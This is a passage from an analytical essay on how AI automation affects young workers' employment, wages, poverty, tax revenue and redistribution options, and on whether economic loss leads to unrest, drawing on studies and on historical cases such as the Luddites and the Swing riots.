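Exposed occupations also differ from others in ways unrelated to AI. They employ more graduates and more people who can work from home, and some are more sensitive to interest rates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore compare the most and least exposed fifths of occupations again after allowing for these differences. The table shows how much worse employment of 22-to-25-year-olds did in the most exposed fifth than in the least exposed.

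| Differences between occupations taken into account | Gap in employment growth, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 percentage points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
| Working from home | 15.2 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | 9.1 |
| All three | 8.0 |

Adjusting for interest rates hardly changes the gap, but adjusting for education halves it, and the 8.0 in the last row is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Graduates may have fared worse for reasons other than AI, in which case the estimates that don't adjust for education overstate AI's effect. Or AI may do its damage by replacing what people learn at college, in which case adjusting for education removes part of the effect the study is trying to measure. We can't tell from the data which explanation is right.

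Timing is another difficulty. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, and many companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic were starting to cut back. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* notes that job postings in exposed occupations began their steeper decline that year in Iscenko and Millet's data, before ChatGPT existed. Another study, which Nemecek summarizes for the innovation group SSTI, used more than 10 million LinkedIn profiles and also found a decline that began before ChatGPT. The classes of 2021 and 2022 were already entering exposed jobs at lower rates, and more slowly, than earlier graduates.

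So AI can't have started the slowdown, but it could have prolonged it. The main reason to think so is that young people's position has kept getting worse. Exposed occupations were back to about their pre-pandemic position by November 2022, so the later fall was not just a return to normal. The gap was still growing in mid-2026, long after interest rates had peaked.

The size of the employment gap for young workers also depends on the data. ADP's records cover far more people than the household survey, but they overrepresent large firms and occupations exposed to AI. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, acknowledges that the gap is larger in these records than in national surveys. It also reports that estimates allowing for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to technical choices.

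Studies that compare workers exposed to AI with everyone else can instead understate any harm from AI. EIG (2025), a report by the Economic Innovation Group, found that highly exposed workers had better pay and less unemployment than others. But they also had more education, and would probably have been better off than others even without AI.

Many of these studies also cover years in which AI was less capable and less common at work. *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact* (Smith, 2026) reports that two-thirds of firms in Texas said they used AI in May 2026, up from 40 percent two years earlier. The investor Marc Andreessen, quoted by Fairlie and Wu, argues that before December 2025 AI was not good enough to do the jobs firms were cutting. If he is right, much of the harm that researchers found before then had other causes, but findings of no harm from that period are also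 weak evidence about the years ahead.

AI has probably made it harder for young people to get jobs whose tasks it can take over. Plausible estimates of the effect range from almost nothing to most of the 19 percent.

### Pay and poverty

Wages are growing by about 3.5 percent a year before inflation, which Goldman calls subdued, even though the economy has ample profits and investment. Economists have found it difficult to say whether AI contributes to the slow wage growth.

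In the ADP records, firms have responded to AI by changing how many people they hire, not what they pay them. But these records cover only base pay, not bonuses or shares. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), by two economists at the investment firm Apollo, reaches the opposite conclusion. It compares 321 occupations between 2015 and 2025, using data on how much people in each occupation use Claude. After 2023, real wage growth was 6.7 percent lower in occupations with high use, while employment was unaffected. Edlich and Slok estimate the loss at $28 billion a year for 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each.

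If that is right, AI is already reducing pay without reducing employment, which is the case that matters most for whether automation leads to poverty. The lowest-paid quarter of workers lose 10.7 percent and service workers lose 24.3 percent, while top earners show no significant effect. But the loss for service workers is so large that AI is unlikely to be the only cause. Low-paid service workers got unusually large raises during the post-pandemic labor shortages, so their pay growth would probably have slowed after 2023 anyway. The Danish study, which followed individual workers rather than occupational averages, found no effect on pay.

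These wage comparisons leave out people who never got the job they trained for, who may lose the most. The unemployment rate of recent graduates has exceeded 5 percent and is now higher than the whole workforce's for the first time in more than three decades, according to the Russell Sage Foundation's *The Changing College-to-Work Transition and The Rise of Precarious Graduates*. People who start their careers in a bad job market often earn less for years afterward. About 40 percent of recent graduates work in jobs that don't require a degree, but that has been true for decades, so AI can't be the main reason.

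None of these studies measures poverty. The official American poverty rate fell from 11.5 percent in 2022 to 10.6 percent in 2024, which shows only that any early effect of AI was too small to outweigh other influences. Long-term unemployment is a better early warning, because in most states benefits run out after six months or less. The Minneapolis Fed's *Are Americans still looking* (2026) found that the rate of long-term unemployment had been stable since August 2025. For most groups, though, the long-term unemployed are a larger share of all job seekers than before the pandemic. Graduates are still less likely than others to be unemployed long-term, but the gap is shrinking.

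### Workers in poorer countries

In poorer countries, the jobs most exposed to AI are often ones that companies in rich countries moved there. Call center jobs are an example, because chatbots can answer many of the questions callers ask.

AI could hurt or help the Philippines, which has one of the world's largest call center industries. If chatbots come to handle most calls, many of these jobs will disappear. But companies that use AI only for the simplest calls may move more of the remaining calls to countries where labor is cheap. That would help Filipino workers while it lasted, much as mechanized spinning helped the handloom weavers.

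There is far less research on workers in poorer countries than on American workers, and no equivalent of the ADP records. A fall in employment in those countries could go unnoticed for longer, and many of the people affected would have no unemployment benefits.

### Goldman Sachs and the next recession

Forecasters mostly expect larger effects than anyone has measured so far. Joseph Briggs of Goldman Sachs estimates that AI could displace up to 9 percent of workers, and that slower hiring could reduce employment by another 3 percent (Lichtenberg 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). His estimate uses the bank's assumption that AI will eventually raise productivity in rich countries by 15 percent.

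Briggs thinks most of this would happen in recessions. The share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks, secretaries and machine operators, held steady while the economy grew but fell in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and never recovered. In 25 occupations that past technologies disrupted, employment fell by an extra 4 percent over five years for each percentage-point rise in national unemployment. One explanation is that firms use downturns to make cuts and reorganizations they had put off.

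This would explain why AI has caused so few layoffs yet, and it makes the low number less reassuring. Goldman expects both hiring and layoffs to stay low through 2027, with no recession and economic growth of 2.4 percent. But the evidence for the theory comes from only a few recessions, and from technologies that improved slowly enough for firms to delay automating. If AI becomes much cheaper than office workers within a year or two, competition could force firms to automate even during a boom.

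A displacement of 9 percent is also very different from an unemployment rate of 9 percent, because the effect on unemployment depends as much on how fast jobs are lost as on how many. In June Briggs described the same figure as about 15 million workers over a decade, and said they would be "reallocated to new positions". American employers already lay off that many people every nine or ten months. If the 15 million lose their jobs evenly over ten years and each takes six months to find another, about 750,000 of them are out of work at any time, which adds less than half a percentage point to unemployment. If a recession squeezes the same losses into two years and each person needs a year to find work, unemployment rises by about 4.5 points.

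The estimate isn't very stable. In August 2025, Goldman used the same assumption about productivity and put displacement at 6 to 7 percent, within a range of 3 to 14 percent.

### McKinsey on changing occupations

*Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), from the consulting firm McKinsey, estimates that about 11 million American workers may need to leave declining occupations over the next decade. The estimate ranges from 6 to 16 million, depending on how fast firms adopt automation and how that affects their demand for labor. The researchers think the economy could still create more jobs than automation replaces.

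In this forecast, the difficulty is moving workers from the old jobs to the new ones. More than 70 percent of the declining employment is in the lowest-paid two-fifths of jobs, mainly in offices, shops and transportation. About 60 percent of the growing employment is in the best-paid two-fifths, in fields such as health care, construction and management. Only one in seven of the workers who must change jobs could do so with little or no retraining, and about 85 percent of the growing jobs require a certificate or other credential. An office clerk in her fifties may therefore gain little from a shortage of nurses. Although the forecast is optimistic about the number of jobs, many American factory workers displaced by a similar kind of change never made up their lost earnings.

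### Anthropic's scenarios to 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's research institute, calculates what would follow from different speeds of AI progress but gives no probabilities. In its version of the task model, AI competes with cognitive workers, who have management, professional, sales and office jobs, but not with other workers, such as electricians and construction workers. Cognitive workers who lose their jobs have to look for work in the other group's occupations, which takes time, so unemployment rises.

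| Scenario | GDP in 2030, compared with no AI | Effect on workers by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Modest | 1.6% higher | Unemployment rises by 0.1 percentage points |
| Substantial | 8.3% higher | Cognitive employment falls by 4% |
| Extreme | 32% higher | Nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed |

In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and the labor share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent. If total income without AI is set at 100, it is 132 in this scenario. Workers as a group receive about 59 of that, almost the same as the 60 they would have received without AI, and owners of capital receive all the additional income. But cognitive wages are 11.5 percent lower than they would have been, while other wages are 34 percent higher, because cheap office work raises the value of jobs that AI can't do.

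Some of the model's assumptions make that result look better than it otherwise would. The model assumes that a displaced software engineer who becomes an electrician immediately earns an electrician's full wage, although displaced workers in the past often took large pay cuts. It also leaves out robots and the possibility that other people lose their jobs because the unemployed spend less. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge these omissions, and end their analysis at 2030 largely because robots could change the results after that.

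They also asked 10,980 American adults how capable and widespread they expected AI to become. With the median answers as inputs, the model produces results close to the substantial scenario.

In all three scenarios, almost all of AI's effect comes after 2027. The model therefore predicts weak effects in 2026 whether AI turns out to be a minor technology or a revolutionary one. The extreme scenario is not an upper limit, since the AI Futures Project thinks AI could be able to do all white-collar work well before 2030, although firms would need time to use it.

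Berger expects AI to change work much more slowly, over years and probably decades, through a long series of sudden shifts in individual occupations. He thinks recessions will remain the main cause of unemployment. His view fits the American record so far, in which customer service, graphic design, marketing and software have suffered while the total number of jobs has grown.

### Amodei's forecast

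In May 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within one to five years. The forecast runs until May 2030, so it could still come true, but there is little sign of it yet. Claims for unemployment benefits are at a record low, and the worst credible figure for entry-level work is the fall of 11 percent among young people in exposed occupations, not all of which is due to AI. Altman has also said he expected more displacement by now.

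In an essay Lichtenberg describes, the political writer Richard Hanania argues that forecasts like Amodei's leave out how offices work. Managers may keep staff AI could replace because they like having people to supervise, need someone to share the blame when things go wrong, or would feel bad about firing them. These motives can delay layoffs, but they do much less to protect people a firm hasn't hired yet, which is consistent with what has happened to the young. They also protect fewer people if new companies with hardly any staff can undercut the old ones.

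Amodei has since used a more optimistic argument. By May 2026 he was referring to the Jevons paradox, the observation that people may use more of something in total when it becomes more efficient. He suggested that if AI does 90 percent of a job, everyone can do the remaining 10 percent. But a worker who spends all day on that 10 percent can get through ten times as much work as before, so everyone keeps a job only if customers want ten times as much. If they want only twice as much, the employer needs a fifth of the staff. The argument no longer applies once AI can also do the last 10 percent.

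## When lost wages become poverty

Besides wages, a household may have income from capital, such as dividends, interest and rent, or receive transfers:

household income = wages + capital income + transfers

How much this income can buy depends on prices. Automation leads to poverty only if wages fall and nothing else makes up for the loss.

### The household account under heavy automation

Wages would fall for many people whose work AI takes over, and perhaps for nearly everyone if machines could do all work. Total capital income would rise, but it would go to the owners of capital. Transfers would rise automatically only as far as existing rules allow, and any further increase would need a new political decision. American unemployment insurance, for example, generally pays laid-off workers about half their old wage, up to a cap, for 26 weeks (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, *How Might Fiscal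 Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, 2026).

Price changes could reduce the harm from lost wages or make it worse. Suppose a household earns $3,000 a month, pays $1,000 in rent and spends the rest on goods that machines can make. If automation cuts its wage to $2,000 and halves the price of those goods, the household can still buy everything it bought before, as long as its rent stays the same. If the rent rises to $1,500, it can buy only half as many goods.

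Suppose automation doubles the economy's real output while the labor share falls from 60 to 20 percent.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 200 |
| Wages | 60 | 40 |
| Capital income | 40 | 160 |

Wages fall by a third, from 60 units to 40. Restoring the lost 20 units would take 10 percent of output, or 12.5 percent of capital income, and would leave the owners with 140, three and a half times what they had before. Compensation would cost more if some workers gained while total wages fell by the same amount. If electricians' pay rose by 10 and office workers' pay fell by 30, total wages would still fall by 20, but making up every loss would take 30.

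Such an economy would produce more than enough for everyone, so poverty would result from how people shared the output. But this assumes that the state can reach the owners and tax them without reducing output much.

### Who owns the capital

If everyone in the example owned an equal share of the capital, the average person would need no compensation, because capital income would rise by six times as much as wages fell. In reality, ownership is very unequal. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, measures inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States, it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42 percent owned no stocks in 2022.

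The poorer half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in real estate, usually their own homes. Trammell and Patel think an ordinary house is a bad investment for an automated economy, because it doesn't help to produce computers, robots or energy. Most of its value comes from the building or from being near other people, which is why the price of a median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. The companies likely to gain most from AI are often private, so small savers can't easily buy their shares. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent.

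Wealth was very unequal in the past too, but the capital that rich people accumulated also raised wages. That would stop once machines could do every task. Trammell and Patel estimate that the Gini coefficient for income could then reach about 0.95, even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. The coefficient would keep rising if the rich saved at a higher rate and earned higher returns than others, as they do now.

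These figures describe inequality, and a rich enough economy could be that unequal without any absolute poverty. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *Life after work* that most people would be much better off even if wages collapsed, because most families own some assets, and in a vastly richer world even a little capital would probably pay for a comfortable retirement. They have a commercial interest in persuading people to welcome automation, because they founded the company Mechanize to automate work. The essay appears on the company's website and ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs there.

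The argument about small savings depends on the rate of return. A person with $10,000 invested earns $500 a year at 5 percent and $2,000 at 20 percent. Earning $15,000 a year from investments, slightly below the American poverty line for a single person, would take $300,000 at 5 percent or $75,000 at 20 percent. Falling prices would reduce the savings needed, but a quarter of Americans would still have no investment income, because they have nothing to invest.

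Barnett and colleagues accept that people with almost no capital could live badly or even starve. They think the risk is small for citizens of rich democracies, because countries have spent more on welfare as they have grown richer. Public social spending in developed countries has risen from less than 10 percent of GDP in the early twentieth century to between 15 and 35 percent. They calculate that if American GDP and tax revenue both rose tenfold, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay every adult more than $150,000 a year on average. But under the current tax system, revenue would not rise in proportion to GDP if the new income came from capital.

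### Taxes that depend on work

The US federal government collected about $4.9 trillion in the 2024 fiscal year, according to the Congressional Budget Office. Payroll taxes, which apply only to earnings from work, made up 35 percent of this. The personal income tax, which applies to both wages and investment income, made up 49 percent, and the corporate income tax 11 percent. Taxes on work therefore provide between a third and five-sixths of federal revenue, and probably well over half. Dorrell's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* puts taxes on employment at 67 percent of American government revenue and 46 percent of British.

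The United States also taxes capital more lightly than work. Dynan and colleagues estimate the federal tax rate on the extra capital income that AI might generate:

1. New investments that earn an ordinary return pay about 10 percent.
2. Existing assets and unusually high profits pay about 28 percent. Without the ways investors can postpone or escape capital gains tax, this rate would be higher.
3. If half of the income is of each kind, the average is 19 percent. Allowing for tax evasion lowers it to 15 percent.

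The richest fifth of households pay 25.9 percent of their total income in tax, so the government would collect about two-fifths less from the new income than it would at that rate.

Dynan and colleagues apply this to a scenario in which AI makes GDP 35 percent higher after 30 years, 6 percent fewer people work, and all the additional income goes to capital owners in the richest fifth. This still reduces federal debt by 49 percentage points of GDP relative to what it would otherwise be, to roughly 126 percent. If workers in the richest fifth shared the additional income, and the government therefore taxed it at 25.9 percent, the reduction would be 94 points.

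The government still has money in this scenario, unlike in Carvalho's account. But the calculation is too optimistic if total wages fall steeply, because it subtracts neither the tax that displaced workers used to pay nor the cost of any new support for them.

To include that loss in the invented economy, suppose the state taxes wages at 25 percent and capital income at 15 percent, and spends all the revenue on public services. Before automation it collects 15 from wages and 6 from capital, or 21 in total. Afterward, at the same rates, it collects 10 from wages and 24 from capital. Total revenue rises to 34 but falls from 21 to 17 percent of output.

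Now the state pays workers the 20 they lost and taxes these transfers like wages. If public services still cost 21, the tax rate on capital has to rise only from 15 to about 16 percent. If the cost of services doubles along with output, it has to rise to about 29 percent. Dynan and colleagues note that American governments have kept spending on most programs roughly stable relative to GDP for decades, which is a reason to expect the higher figure. But nurses and teachers won't necessarily become more expensive when wages are generally falling, so the lower figure may be closer for some services.

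### Taxing capital that can leave

These rates assume that owners can't avoid the tax by investing elsewhere. Most equipment can't easily be moved, but investors can put new money in another country, and Trammell and Patel explain why this matters more when growth is rapid. Suppose two countries have equal amounts of capital, one raises its tax, and investors then put all their new money into the other. At a return of 5 percent a year, the low-tax country would have twice as much capital as the high-tax one in about a decade. At 100 percent, it would take a year at most.

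Companies today also need workers with the right skills, which limits where they can build factories. Robots would remove much of that constraint. Governments could agree on a common tax rate, but the precedent isn't encouraging. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 on a minimum tax of 15 percent on the profits of large multinational companies, but the United States withdrew its support in January 2025. Trammell and Patel add that in a fully automated world, a country that attracted enough capital with lower taxes might become too powerful for the others to punish.

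Land and minerals are attractive to tax because they can't be moved abroad, but natural resources earn only about 5 percent of the world's income. In the invented economy that would be 10 units, so even a tax that took all of it would cover only half of the lost wages.

Rich people move less readily than their money does, so governments can also tax what residents spend, wherever the income comes from. Trammell and Patel note that in a simple model of a fully automated economy, a flat tax on consumption doesn't discourage saving if the revenue is shared out equally. Dynan and colleagues cite two economists, Korinek and Lee Lockwood, who expect governments to rely more on consumption taxes as capital's share of income rises.

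A consumption tax would still let ownership become more concentrated, so Trammell and Patel prefer a progressive tax on capital itself, ideally a global one. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, separates this proposal from the prediction it rests on, that labor's share of income will fall to zero. If workers still earned 20 percent of a country's income, companies would have more reason to stay near them, and the state could tax wages as well as capital.

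### What a capital tax could cost

*AI Adoption and Inequality* (Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli, 2025), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, estimates how a capital tax could affect output. It uses a task model fitted to British data on people's jobs, pay and wealth.

High earners have the most work to lose to AI in this model. About 60 percent of people near the top of the income distribution work in occupations highly exposed to AI, compared with 15 percent near the bottom. But high earners own the most shares and other high-return assets, so AI can reduce wage inequality while increasing wealth inequality. The effect is largest if firms choose how much AI to adopt, because replacing expensive workers saves them the most money.

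The study then adds a 15 percent tax on capital and pays out the revenue equally to everyone as a basic income.

| | Effect of AI without the tax | Further effect of the tax |
|---|---|---|
| Output | +20.7% | −26.9% |
| Average wage | −0.5% | −11.8% |
| Gini coefficient for wealth | +13.7 points | −3.7 points |

The poorest households end up better off than without the tax, but the average worker ends up worse off, even with the basic income. Together, AI and the tax leave output about 12 percent below its level before AI. Households lose, in total, more than twice as much income as the tax raises.

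The losses are so large partly because the tax applies to all capital. It makes AI less profitable to adopt and discourages firms from using ordinary equipment, which lowers workers' pay because they have less equipment to work with. The figures compare long-run outcomes in one model of one simple tax, so the direction of the effects is more reliable than their size. A tax that let firms deduct the cost of new investment would do less damage.

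Even after a loss this large, the invented economy could still avoid poverty by compensating workers. Output would be 146 instead of 200, and wages would be 29 if the labor share stayed at 20 percent. Raising workers' income back to 60 would then take about 26 percent of capital income instead of 12.5 percent. A tax that high might shrink the economy further, so how much a state can redistribute depends partly on how much taxing capital reduces output.

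### Countries that own little AI capital

Suppose instead that foreign companies own all the new machines. Output in the country still doubles and wages still fall from 60 to 40, but local owners still earn 40, and the other 120 goes abroad. The country's people now have 80 between them, down from 100. If the government can't tax the foreign owners, making up the lost wages takes half of local capital income instead of an eighth. Poverty here would come partly from scarcity, because the country's people would have less to share.

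This is an extreme case, but some research points in the same direction. In *The Global Impact of AI*, an IMF study, Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025) model a world economy in which countries differ in their industries, readiness to use AI, and access to data and technology, and find that AI widens the income gap between countries. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) point out that AI already relies on insecure, low-paid data work in poorer countries, while a few companies in rich ones capture the value. They propose a wealth tax and a basic income if AI displaces workers. But if most of the wealth was abroad, a poor country could not raise much from the tax or fund much of a basic income by itself.

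Full automation would also remove the main way poor countries have caught up with rich ones. For about 75 years they have grown faster on average, because they could import machines and know-how and put their many underused workers to better use. Trammell and Patel expect this catch-up to stop when machines can run without workers. Natural resources would help some countries, such as the Gulf states, where American companies are building data centers because of the oil. But resource income is small worldwide and often goes to foreigners, who own about half of South Africa's natural resources, for example.

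Barnett and colleagues use Qatar to illustrate how well people could live on the work of others. Migrants make up about 94 percent of its workforce, while citizens have a minimum pension of more than $5,700 a month and can retire at 50. In the analogy, AI systems replace the migrants and humanity replaces the citizens. But Qatar's benefits go mostly to Qataris, and the analogy does not show how someone in Nepal or Malawi would receive a share of AI income earned in California.

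Governments of poorer countries could still tax AI services when local people and firms buy them, as they do with other imports, although customers would bear part of the cost. Their people could also benefit from cheap AI without owning any of it, for instance if it helped a rural clinic diagnose patients more accurately. That would raise living standards, but it would not replace the wages people need for food and rent.

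### How quickly transfers can come and go

Rich countries already have ways to support people who don't work. Bruenig (2026), in *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state*, argues that the solutions to economic insecurity already exist and that productive technology makes them easier to carry out. Most Americans at any given time don't have a job, because they are children, retired, ill, caring for someone or unemployed, which is good evidence that transfers can work on a huge scale. But wages pay for much of this support, through payroll taxes and through parents, whose earnings most children live on. The same methods would still work after mass displacement if governments found another way to fund them.

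The American child tax credit shows how fast a transfer can reduce poverty. In March 2021, Congress temporarily raised it to as much as $3,600 a year for a young child and extended the full amount to families with little or no income. Monthly payments began in July. Child poverty fell from 9.7 percent in 2020 to 5.2 percent in 2021, the lowest on record, according to the Census Bureau's supplemental poverty measure, which counts taxes and benefits. Stimulus checks sent to most households that year also contributed to the drop.

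The larger credit expired at the end of 2021, and there were no new federal stimulus checks. Child poverty more than doubled within a year, to 12.4 percent in 2022, because these payments ended. Inflation also contributed, but mass job loss didn't, since unemployment was lower than in 2021.

Support for displaced workers has lapsed too. A federal program for people who lost jobs to foreign trade offered retraining, and it paid those aged 50 or over half the gap between their old wage and a lower new one for up to two years. There is fairly good evidence that workers eligible for these payments were more likely to find new jobs. Congress let the program's authorization lapse, and people who lost their jobs after June 2022 can't claim. Social Security has been much harder to cut, partly because retired people feel they have earned it.

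A state with enough revenue, a working payment system and the will to keep paying can prevent a great deal of poverty within months.

### What each remedy would have to pay for

In *Economic Policy for AGI*, Jacobs and Imas (2026) judge eleven policies partly by how practical they are and whether they would work in different economic scenarios. The policies' costs depend heavily on the scenario. The table gives rough costs for Dynan and colleagues' severe scenario, in which about 10 million fewer Americans work. It assumes that a public job pays $20 an hour.

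| Policy | What it has to pay for | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Basic income of $15,000 | Everyone in the country | More than $5 trillion a year |
| Benefit of $15,000 for the jobless | 10 million additional people out of work | $150 billion a year |
| Public jobs | Wages for 10 million people, plus supervision, training and equipment | More than $400 billion a year |
| Wealth fund that pays everyone $15,000 | Assets that earn 5 percent a year | About $100 trillion, once |

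A basic income costs more than 30 times as much as a benefit for the jobless because most of the money goes to people who still have other income. The government could lower the net cost by taking much of the money back in tax, but tax rates would have to be high. Replacing existing benefits with a basic income would reduce the cost further but could hurt the people who most need help. Dynan and colleagues cite research finding that this change would shift money toward middle-income people and toward adults without children or disabilities.

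A targeted benefit is cheap only while few people need it, and it doesn't cover people who keep their jobs at much lower pay. If most adults lost most of their wages, a targeted benefit would cost nearly as much as a basic income, which would be simpler to run.

A public wealth fund has to acquire assets before it can pay anyone. The government can't currently buy $100 trillion worth, roughly half of everything American households own, so a fund would have to start small or wait for much higher returns. The government could also require AI companies to hand over shares. Public ownership is harder for a new government to reverse than a tax on profits, and companies that hide profits from the tax authorities still want to reward their shareholders, which would include the public. But somebody has to choose the investments, and politicians might interfere.

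Taxes on AI firms don't support anybody until the government spends the money. They also require a definition of an AI firm, which will become harder to write as ordinary companies build AI into more of what they do. And they might raise too little at first. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) models an economy in which one company controls AI. In the model, the company's early profits are too small to compensate the workers AI displaces, so the government also has to tax workers whose pay AI has raised, such as machine learning engineers. As AI improves, a tax on the company's profits becomes enough.

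Jackson and Kanik also find that the tax rate depends on whether the government is trying to prevent absolute or relative poverty. In the version of their model with competing AI firms, the government taxes the workers who gain most. As AI improves, the rate needed to keep displaced workers at their old standard of living rises at first and later falls, because growing incomes make the same support easier to afford. The rate needed to preserve their share of GDP keeps rising. The model assumes that taxes on wages don't discourage work, so real governments would find both goals harder.

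Others want the money to pay for jobs. *Tax AI to Create Jobs* (2026), an op-ed by Representative Greg Casar in The American Prospect, proposes using AI revenue for a mass employment program. In *On AI* (2026), Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents on the economy, argues that full employment should be the main goal. Sperling objects that a basic income pays people regardless of need and accepts permanent joblessness instead of fighting it, and makes the same criticism of "AI dividend" plans, which would give every American an equal payment from AI's gains. Irwin and Brown report that Sperling would spend the gains on jobs in caregiving, education and public services.

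Public jobs cost more per person than benefits, but the public gets work done in return. They may also be more popular. In a survey of 12,000 Americans that Dynan and colleagues cite, respondents considered a world where machines did almost all paid work; 39 percent preferred guaranteed public jobs and 31 percent preferred a universal cash payment. Dynan and colleagues think care for children and older people would suit such a program, because some of this work needs little training or equipment and many families can't afford enough care. Construction employed many people on public programs in the 1930s, but it now depends much more on skilled workers and machines.

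A job program can't replace benefits for people who are too ill to work or are caring for relatives. It could also become very expensive if its jobs paid better than private ones, because people would leave low-paid work to take them. If machines could eventually provide care as well, much of the wage would in effect be a transfer payment that people had to work to receive.

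## Whether economic loss leads to unrest

Most poor people in history have not rebelled, and many of those who did were far from the poorest. This makes it less certain than the pessimistic scenario suggests that people will revolt if transfers don't make up for their lost wages.

### Why people rebel, and why most don't

The political scientist Ted Gurr argued in *Why Men Rebel* (1970) that people rebel over relative deprivation, the gap between what they feel entitled to and what they think they can get. For income, a simple measure is

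relative deprivation = (expected income − attainable income) ÷ expected income

A paralegal who expected to earn $80,000 but can now earn only $40,000 has a deprivation of 0.5. A cleaner who always expected to earn $30,000 and does has a deprivation of zero, despite being poorer. James Davies had already argued in 1962 that revolutions were most likely when a long period of improvement ended in a sharp reversal, because people's expectations keep rising after their incomes have begun to fall. His theory is known as the J-curve.

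By this reasoning, displaced office workers could be very angry. Many borrowed money for degrees that were supposed to lead to a career, and their incomes would fall while the owners of AI got richer. Graduates who never found the job they trained for could feel the same even if they were never poor.

Economists tend to treat joining a revolt more like taking a job. A person joins if

chance of success × gain > wage given up + expected punishment

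People who lose their jobs give up less in wages if they join a rebellion. AI could also increase what they stand to gain from one, because there would be more wealth to seize. Oeindrila Dube and Juan Vargas found both effects in Colombia's civil war (*Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict*, 2013). Violence rose in coffee-growing areas when the price of coffee fell, which lowered laborers' wages, and in oil-producing areas when the price of oil rose.

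This theory suggests that office workers are less likely to rebel. A laid-off accountant may still have a house, some savings and the clean record she needs for her next job, so she could lose a lot if she were arrested. The evidence on unemployment is mixed. *Do Working Men Rebel?* (Eli Berman and colleagues, 2011) found that in Afghanistan, Iraq and the Philippines, areas with more unemployment had fewer insurgent attacks on the government.

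Sociologists such as Charles Tilly put more weight on organization and opportunity. They argue that grievances are common everywhere, but people can act on them only if they have leaders, money and places to meet, and if the government looks weak or divided. Even then, each person is tempted to stay at home, since a successful revolt would also benefit those who took no part. Office workers who lost their jobs would find it hard to organize, because they would no longer see their colleagues every day and few of them belong to unions. People whom firms never hired wouldn't know who else was in their position. But office workers are used to running meetings and writing to strangers, so they might learn to organize quickly.

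### The Luddites

The Luddites, who broke textile machinery in the English Midlands and North between 1811 and 1816, are the usual example of a revolt against automation, but only some of them were resisting it. In Nottinghamshire they smashed knitting frames of a kind that stocking makers had used for two centuries. They objected that employers were using the frames to make shoddy goods, hiring untrained workers and cutting pay. In Yorkshire the rioters included croppers, skilled and well-paid men who finished woolen cloth, and the machines they attacked did replace them.

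The Luddites were also angry because war had closed export markets and bread was expensive. They belonged to close-knit trades whose members had long acted together. The historian Eric Hobsbawm called machine breaking "collective bargaining by riot", a way for workers to pressure employers when unions were illegal.

The handloom weavers lost more than half their pay, but they seldom broke machines on a large scale. The main exception came during a slump in 1826, when crowds in Lancashire destroyed about a thousand power looms in a few days. Long decline alone seems to have led to less unrest than a sudden crisis on top of it, much as Davies's theory predicts.

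### Threshing machines and Captain Swing

English farm laborers provide a better test, because historians can compare thousands of places. Threshing, which separates grain from its husks, provided up to half of a laborer's winter income. A horse-driven machine let each worker thresh about five times as much. In August 1830 laborers in Kent began what became known as the Swing riots, which spread to 45 counties and included more than 3,000 cases of arson, looting, machine breaking and attacks on the authorities.

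In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) located threshing machines by searching agricultural surveys and the advertisements in 60 regional newspapers. They compared the machines' locations with those of riots across 9,674 parishes. Riots occurred in 13.6 percent of the parishes without a recorded machine and in 26.1 percent of those with one.

That comparison could be misleading if, for example, farmers avoided buying machines where laborers were already restless. Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes with different soils. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, and English farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Parishes with more clay had fewer machines and fewer riots in 1830, but about as much unrest as other parishes before the machines spread. The machines therefore probably caused some of the riots.

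By this method, each recorded machine led to about 6.5 additional riots, compared with an average of 0.3 riots per parish. The newspapers missed most machines, which helps explain the large estimate. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those had a machine advertised in the newspapers. If there were about nine real machines for each recorded one, each machine led to less than one additional riot.

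In the half of parishes closest to a manufacturing town, where laborers had more alternative work, the association between machines and riots was only a third as strong as in the more distant half. The association was stronger where landowners had enclosed the common land on which laborers used to keep animals. These comparisons don't use the soil method, and Caprettini and Voth call them suggestive.

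Machines were only one cause of the riots. The harvest was poor, and news of revolutions in France and Belgium had arrived. Riots were also more common in densely populated parishes and near the first outbreak, which fits the theory about organization. Even among parishes with a recorded machine, about three in four had no riots.

Caprettini and Voth write that technological unemployment has rarely caused social unrest so far, but that this could change. The laborers of 1830 lost much of their income quickly, and the machine responsible was often in a nearby barn. Later automation mostly affected smaller groups, such as telephone operators, and more gradually. If AI displaced office workers within a few years, the pace would be closer to that of 1830. Like the laborers, they might also struggle to find other work if AI took over many occupations at once.

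### Cuts in government spending

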